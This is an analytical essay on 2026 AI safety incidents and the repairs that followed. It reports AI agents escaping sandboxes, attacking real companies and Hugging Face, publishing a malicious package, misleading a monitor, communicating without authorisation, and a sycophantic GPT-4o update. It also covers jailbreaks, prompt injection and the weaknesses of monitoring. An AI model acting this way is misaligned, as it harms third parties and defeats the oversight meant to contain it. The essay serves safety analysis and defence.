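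Anthropic later published a longer assessment of what the models had done:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated third-party accounts, then stopped when it realised that they were real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

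In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task. The company had missed this incident in July because its first search for affected transcripts was incomplete.

The three incidents from July came from six test runs, which Anthropic found among roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. That is about one run in 23,500. If the rate were the same for every test, a team watching 1,000 runs for bad behaviour would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing even one such run. It is much easier to test for a hazard, such as an open internet connection, than for the rare incidents it allows. Trying to load an outside web page from inside the environment would have revealed the connection on the first day.

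### Why the first diagnosis was too narrow

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they saw was a simulation. If that were right, correcting a network setting would fix almost the whole problem. The later assessment withdrew the strong claim about what the models believed, and found that they had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them carry on and were willing to do harm to finish a task.

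To check this, researchers restarted the models from points in the original transcripts and gave them different evidence. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 barely changed its behaviour when they made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may also have stopped by chance, since it continued the attack in most of its restarted runs.

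Both diagnoses are partly right. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, so closing the connection prevents a repeat in the same tests. But it doesn't change what a model might do if it found an open connection elsewhere.

### The rules for evaluation partners

Anthropic paused external cyber tests of its unreleased models while it worked on repairs. In August it admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a list of practices, and then let the tests resume. The practices are a mix of technical barriers and procedures that a person or a model has to follow.

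| Practice | Kind | How it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The sandbox can reach nothing outside except the model's own service, and access keys stay outside the sandbox | Technical | Someone configures it wrongly |
| The partner verifies this before every evaluation | Procedural | Someone skips the check |
| The model first looks for weaknesses in the sandbox, under close human supervision | Procedural | The model misses a weakness |
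| The partner confirms that the exercise has a solution | Procedural | The target goes offline later |
| The prompt states which targets and actions are allowed | Procedural | The model ignores it |
| A monitor alerts a person and ends any run that leaves its scope | Technical | The monitor misjudges what the model is doing |

Requiring every exercise to be solvable is useful and takes little effort. An agent that can't solve an exercise as intended will often try another way, and may end up outside the exercise. A solvable task removes one reason for this, which is better than asking the agent to stay within the exercise.

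Anthropic also tells partners to write boundaries as instructions. A prompt should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than that it has no internet access, because the instruction still applies if somebody misconfigures the network. In July, the false claim that they had no access gave the models a reason to think the real systems they found were simulated.

Instructions have limits, however. Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30% figure may overstate how often they would do it on real systems. But a 30% failure rate is far too high to rely on the prompt alone.

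The new live monitors look stronger, and Anthropic reports that they reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents. In its own tests and training, a similar program blocks suspicious actions, ends the task and alerts a person. But engineers designed the monitors after seeing the incidents, and the next failure may look different. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5's reasoning also misled an offline monitor.

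The published practices require a monitor that can end an exercise, but they don't mention giving the model a way to end it. In some of the runs the model tried to stop the task, and the January intrusion followed a failed attempt to do so. Giving the model a working way to stop would take little effort.

### Tests that need the internet

Tests run without internet access by default, but some can't be realistic without it. For these, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop runs that go outside their scope.

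This exception matters because of the fourth incident Anthropic dealt with in the summer, before it found the one from January. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet. According to ai.rud.is, the institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs a model took unauthorised action against real targets. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. A perfectly sealed sandbox was not an option, because the test was meant to allow internet access. In such a test, partners depend on the prompt, the monitor and the model's own judgement, which are weaker safeguards than having no connection.

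In a follow-up letter, US congressman Casar asked Anthropic to commit to guardrails that guarantee no recurrence, and complained that its first response had not addressed this. He also asked again whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular, a security company, had noticed unusual activity in the test environments before July 23. The second request is more useful, because network records could show whether somebody missed a warning, while no company can honestly guarantee that a model will never break into anything. Anthropic could make a narrower guarantee that no sealed test will start until a program has tried and failed to reach the internet from inside.

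Anthropic had already spent much of the spring strengthening its security, but says this work didn't cover evaluations, especially third-party ones. It generally reviewed only a sample of their transcripts afterwards, which may eventually reveal a problem but can't prevent it. ai.rud.is reports that, according to the August incidents list and monitoring tables, the affected traffic was in a category sampled at 0.2%.

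### The filters that were off for eleven months

In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Its August 2026 Risk Report disclosed that, until April 2026, these classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with its models and rate their answers.

The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. The Next Web, citing Anthropic's text, reports that the setting turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have blocked. Staff therefore had no alerts to review and could find suspicious conversations only by going back to the raw transcripts.

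About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors had no screening that could stop even the less sophisticated kind of attacker Anthropic worries about. Anthropic wrote that such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors before April 2026.

The company had Claude Sonnet 5 go through every message that people sent during those months. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

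- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams.
- 378 came from contractors whose job was to attack the safeguards.
- 62 came from other conversations.

Staff read all 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

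That conclusion is plausible, but it depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 missed. Staff can't learn that from the flagged transcripts, and a random sample of the others wouldn't help much. If they read 3,000 unflagged exchanges and found nothing, as many as about 1 in 1,000 of all unflagged exchanges could still be harmful, or 133,000 in total. A better check would be to plant some harmful conversations among the real ones and count how many Sonnet 5 finds.

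### Turning the filters back on

Anthropic said it had fixed the problem, according to a news report carried by Webull, an investment platform. Turning the filters back on meets two of the three conditions for a small fix, since the cause is known and the change is local. The third is a test that would catch the fault if it returned.

Anthropic already had the right kind of test. Its February report describes a system that regularly sends the same test questions to its own service and to the Amazon and Google clouds, to check that the classifiers block the same content everywhere. But the report did not treat the contractor platforms as a source of risk, and nobody had added them to the list of platforms to test. The test could therefore have worked perfectly for eleven months without finding the gap.

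The bug bounty also could not reveal that 50,000 contractors were using models with no classifiers, because it tested how strong the classifiers were on a version of the model that Anthropic had set up for participants. Since May 2025, an average of more than 100 people a month had been trying to defeat the classifiers on that version.

A lasting fix would therefore start with a complete list of the ways people can reach a model. Anthropic could generate the list automatically from its access records, so that new platforms appear on it even if nobody remembers to add them. It could also separate the flag's two functions, since an employee with a good reason to turn off blocking seldom has a good reason to turn off the record as well.

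This gap led Anthropic to raise its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité de ses IA* (2026) gives the new rating as low but not negligible. Although the review had found no misuse, Anthropic was right to raise the rating, because the old one relied on safeguards that thousands of people did not face. ai.rud.is also argues that a gap this long in a critical safeguard is not minor, whatever the outcome.

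### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The company had seen a warning sign beforehand but could not measure it. The updated model was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI explained what had gone wrong with the update. It combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI thought that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

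Before the release, the new version did well on the standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. OpenAI released the model because of the favourable results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

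Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In terms of the hierarchy, the company started with a reminder and then removed the hazard. That order was sensible because OpenAI could change the instructions within hours and did not rely on them for long.

OpenAI then changed its launch rules:

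- Someone must explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch, considering testers' impressions as well as measurements.
- Problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality can block a launch, even if the evidence is indirect or qualitative.
- Some users can volunteer to try a new version before its general release.
- Staff give more weight to hands-on testing, and the release process includes tests for sycophancy.

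The sycophancy test is the most dependable of these changes, but it covers only the fault that OpenAI now knows about. The rule on qualitative evidence could catch new faults, but it is easier to ignore because the next vague objection will again come from the same kind of tester as a launch date approaches. OpenAI could strengthen the rule by requiring a named executive to answer each such objection in writing before launch.

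This repair was unusually easy because the old model was still available and worked well. This kind of repair is harder if customers have built products that need the new version, or if every version has the flaw.

### Fixing one jailbreak and accepting the rest

Jailbreaks are flaws of that second kind. A developer can train its model or classifier to recognise one technique, but attackers can look for another. The developer therefore patches the one jailbreak and accepts that more exist.

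In its February report, Anthropic says that for biological weapons it worries most about universal jailbreaks that leave the model's answers detailed and correct. It expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make such a weapon, so a jailbreak that works only briefly or makes the model much less competent matters less.

This is a reasonable way to set priorities, but Anthropic admits it could be wrong. An attacker might get a detailed plan in one session and then carry it out without further help. The company thinks its safeguards would still reduce the risk in that case, but is less confident of this.

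From May 2025 to February 2026, Anthropic learned of some universal jailbreaks against its improved classifiers through its bug bounty and outside testers, but of none that were publicly known. It had fixed all but the most recent, which it was still working on. The fixes took longer than it had hoped. The public report doesn't give the number of jailbreaks or the fix times, so readers can't tell whether "longer" means days or months.

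The company had earlier estimated that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or 37 to 73 days a year. That is a surprisingly large allowance, although the company also expected the jailbreaks to make the model less capable. It said it would consider costly repairs if the jailbreaks became available far more often. Few developers publish such a figure, and this one at least lets critics compare the company's expectation with the record.

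How Anthropic responds to a jailbreak, and how fast, depends on how widely the jailbreak is known, how well it works, what the fix would cost, and how much the fix would inconvenience legitimate users. For example, a classifier that blocked every question about viruses would stop a jailbreak on that topic but also block a student revising for an exam. Few people knowing about a jailbreak is a weak reason to delay the fix, since a developer can't be sure that the person who reported it was the only one to find it.

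Anthropic found that many jailbreaks exploit overlapping weaknesses, so a patch for one may also block others that nobody has reported. A team can test this by setting aside some known jailbreaks while it designs the patch, then trying them on the patched model. If the patch stops most of them, it has made the model somewhat less vulnerable to the whole class.

The company also accepted a gap in its monitoring. In 2025 it planned to have slower, more accurate classifiers review conversations afterwards to find jailbreaks in use. By February it had given this work less priority because the results had not been useful enough to act on. It published both the decision and the reason, which companies don't do for most of the risks they accept.

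### Why prompt injection may never be fully solved

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older flaw in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in the website's database. Programmers can largely prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the text to the database separately. But a language model receives its user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and it may treat any part of that stream as an instruction.

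For this reason the NCSC warns that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and advises them to limit the damage a successful attack could do. OpenAI reached a similar view about the agent in its web browser in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025). It compares prompt injection to scams and considers it unlikely that anyone will ever fully solve it. OpenAI uses its own automated attacker to find new attacks, then quickly patches the agent against them.

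Research gives some support to this pessimism. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In the original evaluations, almost no attacks succeeded against most of these defences. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The defences may still be useful, since many real attackers are less skilled or less patient, but a low failure rate against old attacks is weak evidence of how they will perform against new ones.

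The NCSC's advice corresponds to the upper levels of the hierarchy. Suppose an assistant can read a user's incoming email and send messages. A stranger's email might trick it into forwarding private documents. The developer could train the assistant to ignore such tricks, which will usually work. The developer could also have the user approve each message, which will work until the user gets used to clicking "yes". Or the developer could stop the assistant from sending anything to a new address while it is reading strangers' mail. That blocks this theft even if the email tricks the assistant, but it also makes the assistant less useful, so developers are tempted to choose one of the first two options.

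In its August report, Anthropic accepts one version of this risk on economic grounds, according to ai.rud.is. Some customers have permission to use its models without the biological classifiers, and an attacker might hijack one of their agents. Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that this would give the attacker real help with a weapon. It reasons that if hijacking agents on a large scale were practical, criminals would already be doing it to get free computing, and nobody has seen them succeed. This is probably right about large operations, but it is less convincing for an attacker who needs only one agent for a few weeks and has good reason to stay unnoticed.

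### Which reports count as bugs

A company's bug bounty rules determine which flaws outsiders get paid to report. When OpenAI opened its main programme in 2023, it excluded problems with what its models say, such as jailbreaks, unless they also caused a security problem in one of its services. It explained that these are not separate bugs that an engineer can directly fix. Google gave a similar reason for excluding jailbreaks and harmful content from the bounty it opened for its AI products in October 2025. It asked people to report them inside the product, where its staff could study many reports together. But Google pays for attacks that make an AI product change a victim's account or leak private data.

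Google's distinction makes sense for prompt injection. If the company paid for every sentence that confuses a model, it would get thousands of reports about one weakness it can't remove. By paying for the harmful result instead, it learns which products give a confused model too much power, a problem engineers can fix.

Other reports are out of scope because the company doesn't consider the behaviour a flaw. Anthropic, for example, takes the view that its system prompts need no protection. The label "intended behaviour" is harmless in that case, but a vendor can also use it to close a report about behaviour that is intended but dangerous. An agent that obeys every instruction in a shared document, for example, may be doing what its designers wanted.

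Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and offers smaller amounts for partial successes to keep people interested. Participants sign a confidentiality agreement and may test only eight questions about biology. Anthropic also watches for black markets in jailbreaks, because higher prices there would mean its own payments were too low. This check is useful because the programme depends on attackers choosing to report what they find.

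Researchers object that narrow programmes give people no proper way to report many flaws. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) calls for broad disclosure programmes, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a way to pass reports to every developer affected. Without these, someone who finds a serious problem outside the eight questions may have to either keep quiet or publish it. Confidentiality agreements can protect the public while the company repairs a flaw, but if they have no end date, they can also hide a flaw that the company has decided not to repair.

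Vendors are right that they can't pay for every report, but they could record the unpaid ones and tell each sender whether they have fixed the flaw, accepted it or decided it isn't a flaw. That would cost much less than a bounty.

### How long repairs take

Good data on repair times is scarce, but the published cases suggest that developers often repair a gap quickly once they know about it, and that most of the exposure comes before then. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors had obtained a key to models they were not supposed to use, including Mythos Preview. The company contained the problem within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day, but the route had been open for several weeks and had given access to Mythos Preview for about two of them. Noticing the problem a week earlier would have roughly halved the time Mythos Preview was exposed, while containing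 it in ten minutes would have shortened that time by only 80 minutes.

Whether a developer notices a problem depends partly on staff reporting what they see. Casar points out in his letter that an internal OpenAI team saw agents communicating without authorisation in late May, well before the attack on Hugging Face in July, but nobody escalated it. OpenAI needed a rule about who must be told of such an observation and how soon. This is one case where an administrative control is the right fix, because a better monitor would not have helped with the delay.

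Companies that build products on language models often don't fix the flaws found in them. Cobalt, which tests its customers' security, reported in its *State of Pentesting Report 2025* that customers had fixed 69% of the serious flaws it found overall, but only 21% of those in generative AI applications. Cobalt sells such tests and its customers are not a random sample, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere, but the difference is large. Many of these customers use a model that another company trained, and can't retrain it. They can restrict what the model is allowed to do, wait for the developer to improve it, or leave the flaw open.

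## Engineering programmes and the pauses that accompany them

Some gaps come back after every patch. Suppose a team closes a route from its sandbox to the internet, and a month later an agent finds another. The team closes that too, and an agent finds a third. Each fix takes an afternoon and works as intended, but the sandbox is safe only if the team has closed every route. After several such fixes, it makes sense to rebuild the network so that the agents' machines have no internet connection.

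A developer should consider an engineering programme in at least three situations:

- Many findings have the same cause. Anthropic traced the accidental training on its models' reasoning to several misconfigurations in code that had become messy over time. Correcting each one would have left the messy code in place.
- A safeguard can't grow as fast as the work it covers. Anthropic's reviewers could not keep up with the training environments its automated checks were flagging.
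- The threat is growing faster than the defences. A network that was secure against last year's models may not be secure against this year's, even if nobody has changed it.

Engineering programmes take people and computers away from other work, so a company usually has to pause something. A pause limits harm while the gap is open and frees staff to close it. It also gives everyone whose work has stopped a reason to help with the repair, or to claim that it is finished when it isn't. A company should therefore set the conditions for resuming work before people start asking to resume it.

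### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

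METR's outside investigation found that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They were trying to pass a very difficult hacking test.

OpenAI had already tried a small repair on July 5, after the agents' activity knocked out an internal software service. Its security team blocked a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and began rebuilding the service. The tests then resumed. By July 8 agents had internet access again, and on July 11 they broke into Hugging Face.

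The repair dealt with the weakness the security team knew about. But the response leaders did not know how much the agents had been communicating, although another team had seen some of it in late May. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also criticises the missed warning signs and gaps in monitoring and governance. If the May observation had reached the right people, OpenAI might have started a larger repair before the attack instead of after it.

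### OpenAI's repair programme

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI divided the repair into four areas.

| Area | Main changes |
| --- | --- |
| Research infrastructure | High-risk code runs in isolated virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network controls |
| Monitoring | Automated monitors examine what frontier models think and do when they use tools in training and tests |
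| Alignment | Models get more training against cheating and unauthorised access, and staff must respond when misbehaviour reaches set levels |
| Incident response | New rules specify who must hear about a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it |

In its infrastructure work, OpenAI assumes that any single machine or service may fail. If a model takes over one of them, OpenAI wants a separate barrier to remain between the model and the internet.

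Some easier changes could also have helped. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise the systems around it during the same hacking test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software, which the July tests did not use.

The test also contributed. 198 of its 898 tasks were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved. OpenAI could have removed the unsolved tasks in an afternoon, but it would have lost the part of the test that best measures a very capable model.

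Better instructions and fairer tasks make escape attempts rarer, but they would not have made the rebuild unnecessary. If agents tried to escape in 1,000 out of 10,000 runs, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 10 attempts, and isolation limits the damage from those.

OpenAI has reported one encouraging result from its alignment work. It built a test in which a model could attack the security systems around it instead of completing very hard tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to do this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. The summer's programme may have contributed little to this result, because OpenAI attributes Astra's behaviour to several long-running projects.

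### What OpenAI paused, and what it restarted first

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then decided job by job what could safely resume. It also quarantined the research model's weights.

In early August, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical threshold, it announced further controls on the model, including isolated testing environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for the weights.

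OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time the company had paused any AI development over safety concerns. It had already paused internal access to a model on a smaller scale. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that this model, built for long tasks, failed in ways that existing tests had not captured. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI built new tests, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action and gave users better controls.

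The largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI first used smaller runs to check how its models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. It restarted the large run on August 28, after putting its new safety and security requirements in place, but kept some smaller experiments on hold. Before the restart, OpenAI had said it wanted "more evidence of alignment", which is too vague for an outsider to check. A published pass mark, such as a maximum rate of escape attempts in the smaller runs, would have made the decision much easier to judge.

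Many Astra jobs also had to wait until engineers could move them to the new, more secure environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which is sensible because that work produces the evidence the company needs to decide whether other training can resume. This order also leaves the most profitable work waiting, so managers have a reason to finish the move. But safety research can also be dangerous. The hacking tests that led to the July incident were meant to help OpenAI choose the right safeguards, so a job shouldn't get weaker isolation just because its purpose is safety.

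OpenAI reassigned staff and delayed research for the programme, but it hasn't said how many people it moved or how much research it delayed. In August its safety lead, Mia Glaese, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

### Monitoring and the 30-minute rule

The new monitoring works in stages. Small detectors check a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning, its actions and the whole sequence of events. This keeps the cost down because the expensive investigators look at only a small part of the work.

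OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used for the inference (running of models) it covers. The Next Web overstates this as "a fifth of the machine". If the monitored inference used 30% of a company's computing power, monitoring would take another 6% (0.30 × 0.20). Each additional kind of work the company monitors takes more computing power, so it always has a financial reason to leave something out.

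OpenAI also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting something concerning. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The best part of OpenAI's rule is that, when people are unsure whether a training run is dangerous, anyone who wants to continue it has to show that the alarm is false. In many organisations, an engineer who wants to stop an expensive run has to show that it is dangerous. The rule also protects an engineer who stops a run that turns out to be harmless, because she won't need to explain why she stopped it.

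An hour is still a long time for a fast agent, since some steps in the July attack were only minutes apart. A tired engineer may also not answer a page at night, so OpenAI began building a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds. By November its systems could stop a job after detecting that a model had reached the internet, and could halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The 35 seconds start only with the instruction, so slow detection or a hesitant engineer could still cause a long delay.

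OpenAI says the monitoring it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company checked this already knowing what had happened. An alert also wouldn't have helped if its recipients had reacted like the people who saw the warning signs in May. The rule that recipients must pause a run they can't clear may therefore matter as much as the monitoring.

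### The September pause

The August programme did not fully close the gap. In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and said it had contained the incident. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of these models on October 1, eleven days after the pause began.

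Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and misconfigured services, which they used to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions, and improved its monitoring and its ability to shut jobs down.

According to The Tribune, OpenAI said it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. This doesn't rule out a route that is difficult but hidden, or one that is easy but visible. The standard is realistic, since nobody can prove that a large computer network has no unknown flaws, but it relies heavily on the monitors to catch and stop an agent that uses a visible route.

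An outside review had found problems with those monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches. The review took place earlier in 2026, so it doesn't show that the monitors were still weak in October, but it does give OpenAI a good reason to let the reviewers test again.

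OpenAI's agents also found a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Brotli's developers had corrected the cause in their source code in February, but did not release a new version at the time because nobody knew it was a security problem. Everyone using the released version remained exposed for months after the fix was written. An AI company that rebuilds its own network still depends on how the developers of outside software prioritise their bugs.

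The biggest change was to the internet connection. OpenAI patched one service in July and restricted the network in August, though some research jobs could still reach a short list of approved destinations. In the autumn it removed the connection. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 23, describes offline environments for training and testing, and in November OpenAI said that training frontier models with no live internet access was the responsible approach.

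Removing the connection at the start would have been safer. But a model learning to use the web needs something to practise on, so engineers would have to build and maintain a substitute. OpenAI's earlier, simpler repairs might have seemed reasonable if each had worked, but by September the company had strong evidence that they hadn't.

### Requiring a safety case before training continues

OpenAI published its proposal for safety cases in training on September 28, during the pause. The Indian Express lists several measures that would help developers prevent bad behaviour, besides the sandboxes, records and alerts:

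- People and AI agents check the training data for broken or exploitable tasks.
- Automatic graders penalise models that try to hack their test environment.
- Developers track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and stop if this passes a set level.
- Automatic graders can't see a model's reasoning, so the model doesn't learn to hide it.

Asking for a safety case before training continues is better than asking for one just before release. The model behind most of the July incident was never going to be released, so a pre-release review would have missed it.

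By November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, and that a model needed a safety review before moving from research to employee use and another before public release. But it said only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions. If the group reviews only the decisions that project leaders choose to send it, it will probably miss some of those that most need a second opinion.

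Safety cases also have to account for the size of the training run. Suppose a developer has agents attack a sandbox 1,000 times and none gets out. The true chance of escape could still be as high as about 0.3% per attempt. If a training run includes a million similar attempts, about 3,000 could succeed. A reviewer should therefore ask both whether the sandbox passed and whether the developer tested it often enough for the planned run.

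### Anthropic's spring programme

Anthropic started a company-wide security programme almost four months before it disclosed the July incidents. In early April, its security team decided that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic gives several reasons. Claude Mythos Preview was capable enough that well-resourced attackers might try to steal it. Employees were running so many autonomous agents that the usual access controls were no longer suitable. And the company was building new infrastructure so quickly that a security team of fixed size couldn't keep up.

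The programme took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also switched from training models to working on safeguards, and product teams paused most new features. Anthropic hasn't published the cost. If the 150 engineers spent an average of two months on the programme, their work alone would total 25 engineer-years.

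They reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to model weights or customer data. They also set the computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, made internal services verify each other's identity, retired old shared systems, and extended the monitoring of the company's machines. Blocking traffic by default is especially useful because it protects a new cluster even if its owner forgets about security.

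Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. This is better than a fixed end date, which lets a team leave with its work unfinished, and it rewards teams that finish quickly. But Anthropic has not published the criteria, named who judged whether teams met them, or explained what happened to the teams that had not met them by early summer. Product managers waiting for their engineers to return would have had a strong reason to ask for a lenient judgement.

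The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July happened during evaluations, which the programme did not cover. The company says its internal security did not contribute to them, because they took place in a partner's environment. But when it searched its own recent evaluations, it found some misconfigured sandboxes that models had used. None of these led to a compromise outside the sandbox, but they show that Anthropic had made similar mistakes itself.

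Over the summer, Anthropic also paused higher-risk training environments for unreleased models for several weeks. It built a classifier to detect attempts to escape, and adapted it so that training wouldn't encourage the models to evade it. By the end of August, most reinforcement learning had resumed. Some environments stayed paused until a person could review them, and others until an updated classifier was ready. Restarting in stages is slower than restarting everything on one date, but it allows the riskiest work to stay paused after the rest is ready.

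### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic introduced its Frontier Safety Roadmap as part of the February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The roadmap's goals are public, unlike most of the spring programme's, which were visible only inside the company. By October the roadmap's results were mixed.

| Goal | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Launch ambitious "moonshot" research projects | Met by April 2; Anthropic replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects |
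| Write an internal report on improving safeguards through different data retention rules | Met by April 2 |
| Long-range security research | Anthropic moved one target date from May 15 to September 30 |
| Test its arguments about model alignment | Anthropic did less testing than it had planned |
| Make a strong majority of key improvements to internal security | Due on July 1, 2027 |

Anthropic announced the two early successes on its policy page. Both goals were to start or write something, so readers can easily check that they were met but learn little about safety. Even an excellent report on data retention could change nothing if nobody acts on it. A goal such as "detect 95% of planted harmful conversations by December" would be harder to meet, but readers would learn much more from the result.

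The postponed security research is a better example of how a public roadmap can help. Anthropic moved staff from it to other security work, which may have been the right choice. Without a published date, people outside the company probably wouldn't have known about the delay or been able to question it.

None of these goals is binding, and Anthropic can postpone or retire them. This has some advantages. If missing a goal broke a company's own policy, the company would have a reason to choose easy goals, and a developer can't predict in February what its worst security problem will be in June. Employees can still cite a public goal when they ask for more staff, and critics can compare what the company planned with what it did.

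But the only penalty for missing a roadmap goal is a little embarrassment, which a busy company can tolerate. The exit criteria in the spring programme had a more immediate effect, because a team couldn't return to its own projects until it met them. Anthropic could combine the two by publishing some security goals and naming the work it will postpone until it meets them.

In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and in April it clarified that it could still pause when it saw fit. Within a few months it had paused features, training environments and evaluations. Companies will clearly sometimes pause without having promised to. But Anthropic chose when these pauses started, what they covered and when they ended. A binding commitment matters most when a company doesn't want to pause, and the events of 2026 give little evidence of what Anthropic would do then.

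### Why the incidents happened where coverage was thin

Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on employees' use of frontier models and on frontier training runs, because it considered these the riskiest. It did not monitor the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Both companies had serious incidents outside the areas they considered most dangerous and had chosen to protect.

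This doesn't prove that they ranked the risks badly. Suppose a company's coding agents have a 40% chance per year of causing a serious incident, and its evaluations have a 10% chance. The company can monitor only one of them, and monitoring removes 90% of the risk. It should monitor the coding agents, which reduces their risk to 4%. The next incident is then more likely to come from the evaluations, even though the company ranked the two risks correctly.

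What the companies knew at the time is better evidence of bad ranking. A cybersecurity evaluation asks a capable model to break into a computer, often without the model's usual safeguards, and may repeat this thousands of times. Anthropic now says such tests are unusually likely to produce the behaviour seen in the incidents, because they reward persistence and working around obstacles. Most of this was foreseeable before the incidents. The tests look safe only if the sandbox works, so a ranking should also consider how much harm could follow if it failed.

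OpenAI also underestimated what the model could do, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was why the company had not monitored it, according to The Next Web. That was a mistake in setting priorities, and more engineers would not necessarily have corrected it.

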